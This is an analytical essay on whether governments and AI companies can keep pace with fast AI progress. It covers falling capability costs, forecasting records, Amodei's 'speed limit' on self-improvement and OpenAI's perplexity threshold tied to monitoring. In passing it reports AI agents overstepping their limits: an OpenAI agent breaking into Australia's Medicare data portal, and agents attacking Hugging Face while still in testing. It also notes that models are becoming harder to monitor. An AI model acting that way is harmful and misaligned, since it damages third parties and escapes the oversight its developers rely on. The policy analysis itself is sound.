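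Ball pointed to low unemployment, and also told his Harvard audience that believers in the silent consensus would have expected human disempowerment in general to be "much further along" by now, The Harvard Crimson reports. This counts against the most rapid versions of the argument. But unemployment is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, since people can keep their jobs while AI takes over running the company. Better evidence would be how often managers overrule their AI, and whether the company does better when they do.

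## Whether rules and institutions can keep pace, and proposals to slow AI down

A law that keeps people in charge of companies will achieve little if AI already runs them by the time the law takes effect. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The objection is that a society fails to adapt whenever:

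Time to notice + time to decide + time to act > time until AI changes the problem

Helen Toner's adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare for one dangerous capability. Governments also have to make rules about jobs, companies and AI research, and each rule has its own deadline.

### A rule that takes two years

AI can change a problem just by becoming cheaper. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated how fast its price falls. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they took five tests of mathematics, science and skill at games, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered PhD-level science questions for 30 cents each in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did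 equally well for 0.04 cents each.

The cost of a given AI capability falls by a factor of 13 each year, so it falls by a factor of 169 while a government spends two years making a rule. According to *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute*, Epoch AI compares this to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296. If a harmful use of AI costs $1 million when the government starts work on the rule, only a few groups can afford it. By the time the rule takes effect, the same use costs about $5,900.

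A brand-new capability gets cheaper even faster. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that its cost falls by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. If the quarterly drop shrank steadily from 66% to 32%, the capability would cost about 1/350 as much after two years.

These numbers are rough. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. After two years at those rates, costs would be about 1/600 or 1/10 of their starting level. Developers may also train models specifically for the tests, and answering exam questions differs from doing useful or harmful work. But even a tenfold fall would weaken a rule that relied on the capability being expensive.

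Many rules don't depend on AI staying expensive. A law that makes a hospital responsible for its AI's mistakes still applies when the AI costs a hundredth as much. Firms also take up AI slowly, so governments have more time to make rules about work than about crime. The objection that falling costs will defeat rules is strongest against attempts to control who has a dangerous capability.

### Whether forecasts can buy time

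A government that foresees a capability a year ahead can start its two years of work a year before the capability arrives. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked how well people had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

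Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he also underestimated it. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

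Company leaders' predictions were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. A government that had trusted them would have prepared too early, which usually does less harm than preparing too late.

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have been much more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania therefore separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the lack of disruption "even more puzzling".

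Bad forecasts can also be used to argue against regulation. Geoffrey Hinton now says his 2016 prediction about radiologists was "way early". He had based his view of the profession on a former student who disliked talking to people and only read scans. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) argues that if Hinton can be so wrong, politicians should not write sweeping rules based on even weaker assumptions.

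Hinton's mistake is a good reason not to ban or subsidise an occupation because of a forecast. It doesn't show that waiting is safe, since forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do. Governments can avoid relying on forecasts by passing a law now that takes effect only when models reach a measured threshold. They would then have decided what to do before the problem arises, but the law works only if somebody can measure the right thing.

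### How long institutions take

International agreement takes the longest. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reported that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Two days later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

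Governments can also take a long time to notice an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but the government could not begin to respond for three months. At Epoch AI's average rate, the cost of an AI capability almost halves in that time.

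National governments sometimes fail to decide on AI rules, but that does not always stop states from acting. In May 2026 the White House indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI after the investor David Sacks and others intervened, according to Zvi in *AI #170*. Around the same time, Illinois was about to adopt a law requiring AI developers to submit to outside audits.

Governments have also moved fast. Earlier in 2026, American officials cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed its orders. Zvi's *AI #197* describes how American security agencies and eight large technology companies soon urged everyone to switch to newer standards after AI models found weaknesses in the cryptography that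 protects the internet.

Officials could block the models quickly because they had to persuade only two companies. The cryptography decision was just as quick but will take far longer to carry out, because every organisation has to change its own systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch only in the first half of 2027, according to their joint statement of 5 December, and a small hospital could take years.

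### The calls to slow down

If institutions can't move much faster, the other way for them to keep pace is to make AI change the problem more slowly. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, along with an international agency to inspect the largest projects.

The idea of slowing AI down returned in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. In *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Shivam quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who wrote that "no individual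 actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

In September, Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, institutions have about half as long to respond to each advance.

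Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. That year's models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so studying such behaviour in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

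Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow and thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would help against misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were still in testing.

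### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and set a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people.

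The speed limit is the most specific part of the proposal. For 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a new model that advanced the frontier to develop more capable ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

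Suppose developers need the newest model's help to build the next one. Then the most generations they can produce is:

Generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting)

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait hardly matters while a model takes six months to build. If AI cut the build time to five days, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations from 73 a year to fewer than four. The comparison with a control rod is a good one, because the wait slows development most when it is in danger of running out of control. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and the previous model could continue doing research during it.

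### Perplexity as a speedometer

OpenAI proposes to limit how intelligent models become, as well as how quickly they improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a day before Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure a model's intelligence.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. To calculate perplexity, researchers show the model a text it has not seen before and record the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

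Perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric average of those probabilities)

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, the geometric average is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured on its own internal code. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its scores convert as follows:

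| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Reason productively step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Nobody knows yet |

The differences look tiny, but Pachocki says that when OpenAI moved to a model scoring about 0.76, answers to questions that mathematicians had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI training research as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring probably won't keep up.

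He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they reach a certain milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a limit or a date.

The next day, OpenAI's statement on human control gave the limit a wider purpose. Its first principle is that limits on how far superintelligence is allowed to exceed people should apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second principle is that developers should pass each threshold only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can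 still monitor the model.

### What the companies have paused

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its work while it improved the isolation of its test environments. AFP reported a pause in testing, while Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a pause in training. In September OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Zvi's *AI #188* reports that around the same time OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures.

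Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. Anthropic also delayed company-wide use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that he would extend it if safety work went too slowly.

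Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it would take almost nine such delays to add up to one of the extra years he hoped for in September. His company's 14-day wait is also far shorter than the one he wants Congress to impose. The shorter wait is consistent with his argument that no company can slow down much on its own, but it is equally consistent with his company not wanting to slow down.

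### Whether perplexity measures the right thing

OpenAI wants to stop AI from becoming too intelligent for people to understand, but perplexity measures something other than intelligence. Letting a model reason before it answers makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, so a small improvement near that minimum could mean a large gain in intelligence. Pachocki admits most of these difficulties.

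The measure can miss a lot of progress. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, though they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still built most of what alarmed people in 2025. A limit might even encourage companies to put more effort into the stages it doesn't cover.

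Zvi also doubts that the improvement in perplexity caused the leap in mathematics. OpenAI was improving many things at once, so almost any measure of progress would have risen at about the same time.

Perplexity also can't show how intelligent a model is relative to people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. By this measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it posed little threat to human control, so no perplexity score marks the point where AI becomes too clever for people to understand.

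Perplexity is more useful as an alarm, because developers can track it during training, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would use a score alongside other tests to decide when to stop, and evidence about monitoring to decide when to continue. The alarm doesn't have to measure danger exactly if it goes off early enough, but safety would then depend mostly on the monitoring test. In a reasonable version of that test, researchers would secretly train a model to misbehave and see whether the monitors caught it, though this would have the same blind spot as any test with planted errors.

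Companies would also have to compare scores, but they cut text into tokens of different lengths, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests calculating scores per unit of text instead of per token, which would remove this problem. Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. But a fair test needs text that none of the models has seen, and a company with a copy of the test could train on it, so an independent body would have to keep the text secret and run the test itself.

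### Who would set the limit

OpenAI says that society must determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but its practical proposals are for developers to agree on among themselves. Altman said in July that slowing down must not feel like "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit, or like "collusion among the frontier labs". Avoiding both is hard, because competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and officials who set the limit instead would depend on the companies for most of their information.

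By early October the White House had found a partial way round this. Technology leaders signed an accord there that was only "morally binding", in the phrase Zvi quotes, but it gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. Amodei would prefer a law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects newcomers to be shut out because only rich companies will be able to afford to comply with the rules.

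He is right that Amodei says much more about controlling AI than about controlling regulators. But even without a law of this kind, the government has already blocked models and then changed its mind. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have used this year. His worry about newcomers applies to audits and resident evaluators, which cost a small company proportionately more, but much less to a limit on perplexity. If everyone had to stop at 0.70, OpenAI would probably get there before Microsoft, and Microsoft could catch up while OpenAI waited.

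That makes it harder to dismiss OpenAI's proposal as self-serving, at least if the company means it. But until somebody names a number, OpenAI can look responsible without giving up much. Anthropic called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares, and Zvi reports that its prospectus said the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic's later delays suggest that it was at least partly sincere.

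Voluntary promises are also easy to revise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of safeguards in its safety policy, including the warning signs, before any of its models needed the third. By the time it released such a model in May 2025, it had rewritten the policy and described the fourth level only in general terms, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic said the original promise was outdated, and it may have been, but a company is most likely to see a limit on superintelligence as outdated when it is about to reach that limit.

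### Halting altogether, or not slowing at all

In October 2025, scientists, celebrities and faith leaders called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*). Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

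OpenAI's position is closer to a halt than it looks, because a company that kept to Pachocki's limit could never pass it unless someone invented a better way to monitor AI. Supporters of a ban want proof that superintelligence is safe before anyone tries to build it, while OpenAI would ask for evidence at each threshold. OpenAI says models have already become harder to monitor. Someone who doubts that companies would respect a limit for ten years, with rivals close behind and investors waiting, has a good reason to prefer a ban that governments enforce.

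People who oppose any slowdown can point to the deaths it could cause. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year slowdown delayed cures that would have saved 10 million lives. It would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by more than 1 in 800. On these numbers, someone who thinks that chance is already below 1 in 800 should oppose the slowdown, while someone who thinks it is 10% should support it if a year of research would remove even a fiftieth of the danger. The numbers are invented, and no one can measure the real ones well, but both sides often argue as if only one of these dangers existed.

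### Rivals, open models and falling prices

A slowdown among a few companies may only change who is ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, and its product lead Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rivals and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit.

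Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept to their present pace, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay all of it. They might not keep to that pace, because some of their progress comes from copying. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. To the extent that followers depend on the leaders' models, they will slow down when the leaders do. In September the American and Chinese governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them notice a problem but doesn't limit anyone.

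Open-weight models would be the easiest to check against a limit on perplexity, since anyone can download one and run the test. By then it is too late to withdraw the model, so a government would need some way to make developers submit their models before release. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but a limit that applied to everyone would ban the most capable of them.

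Even a limit that everyone obeyed would only partly answer the objection about pace. It would delay new capabilities, but existing ones would keep getting cheaper. If their cost fell by 32% a quarter, the rate Epoch AI found for two-year-old capabilities, each year they would cost just over a fifth of what they had the year before. A limit on next year's models would also give a hospital no extra time to prepare for attacks that use this autumn's models.
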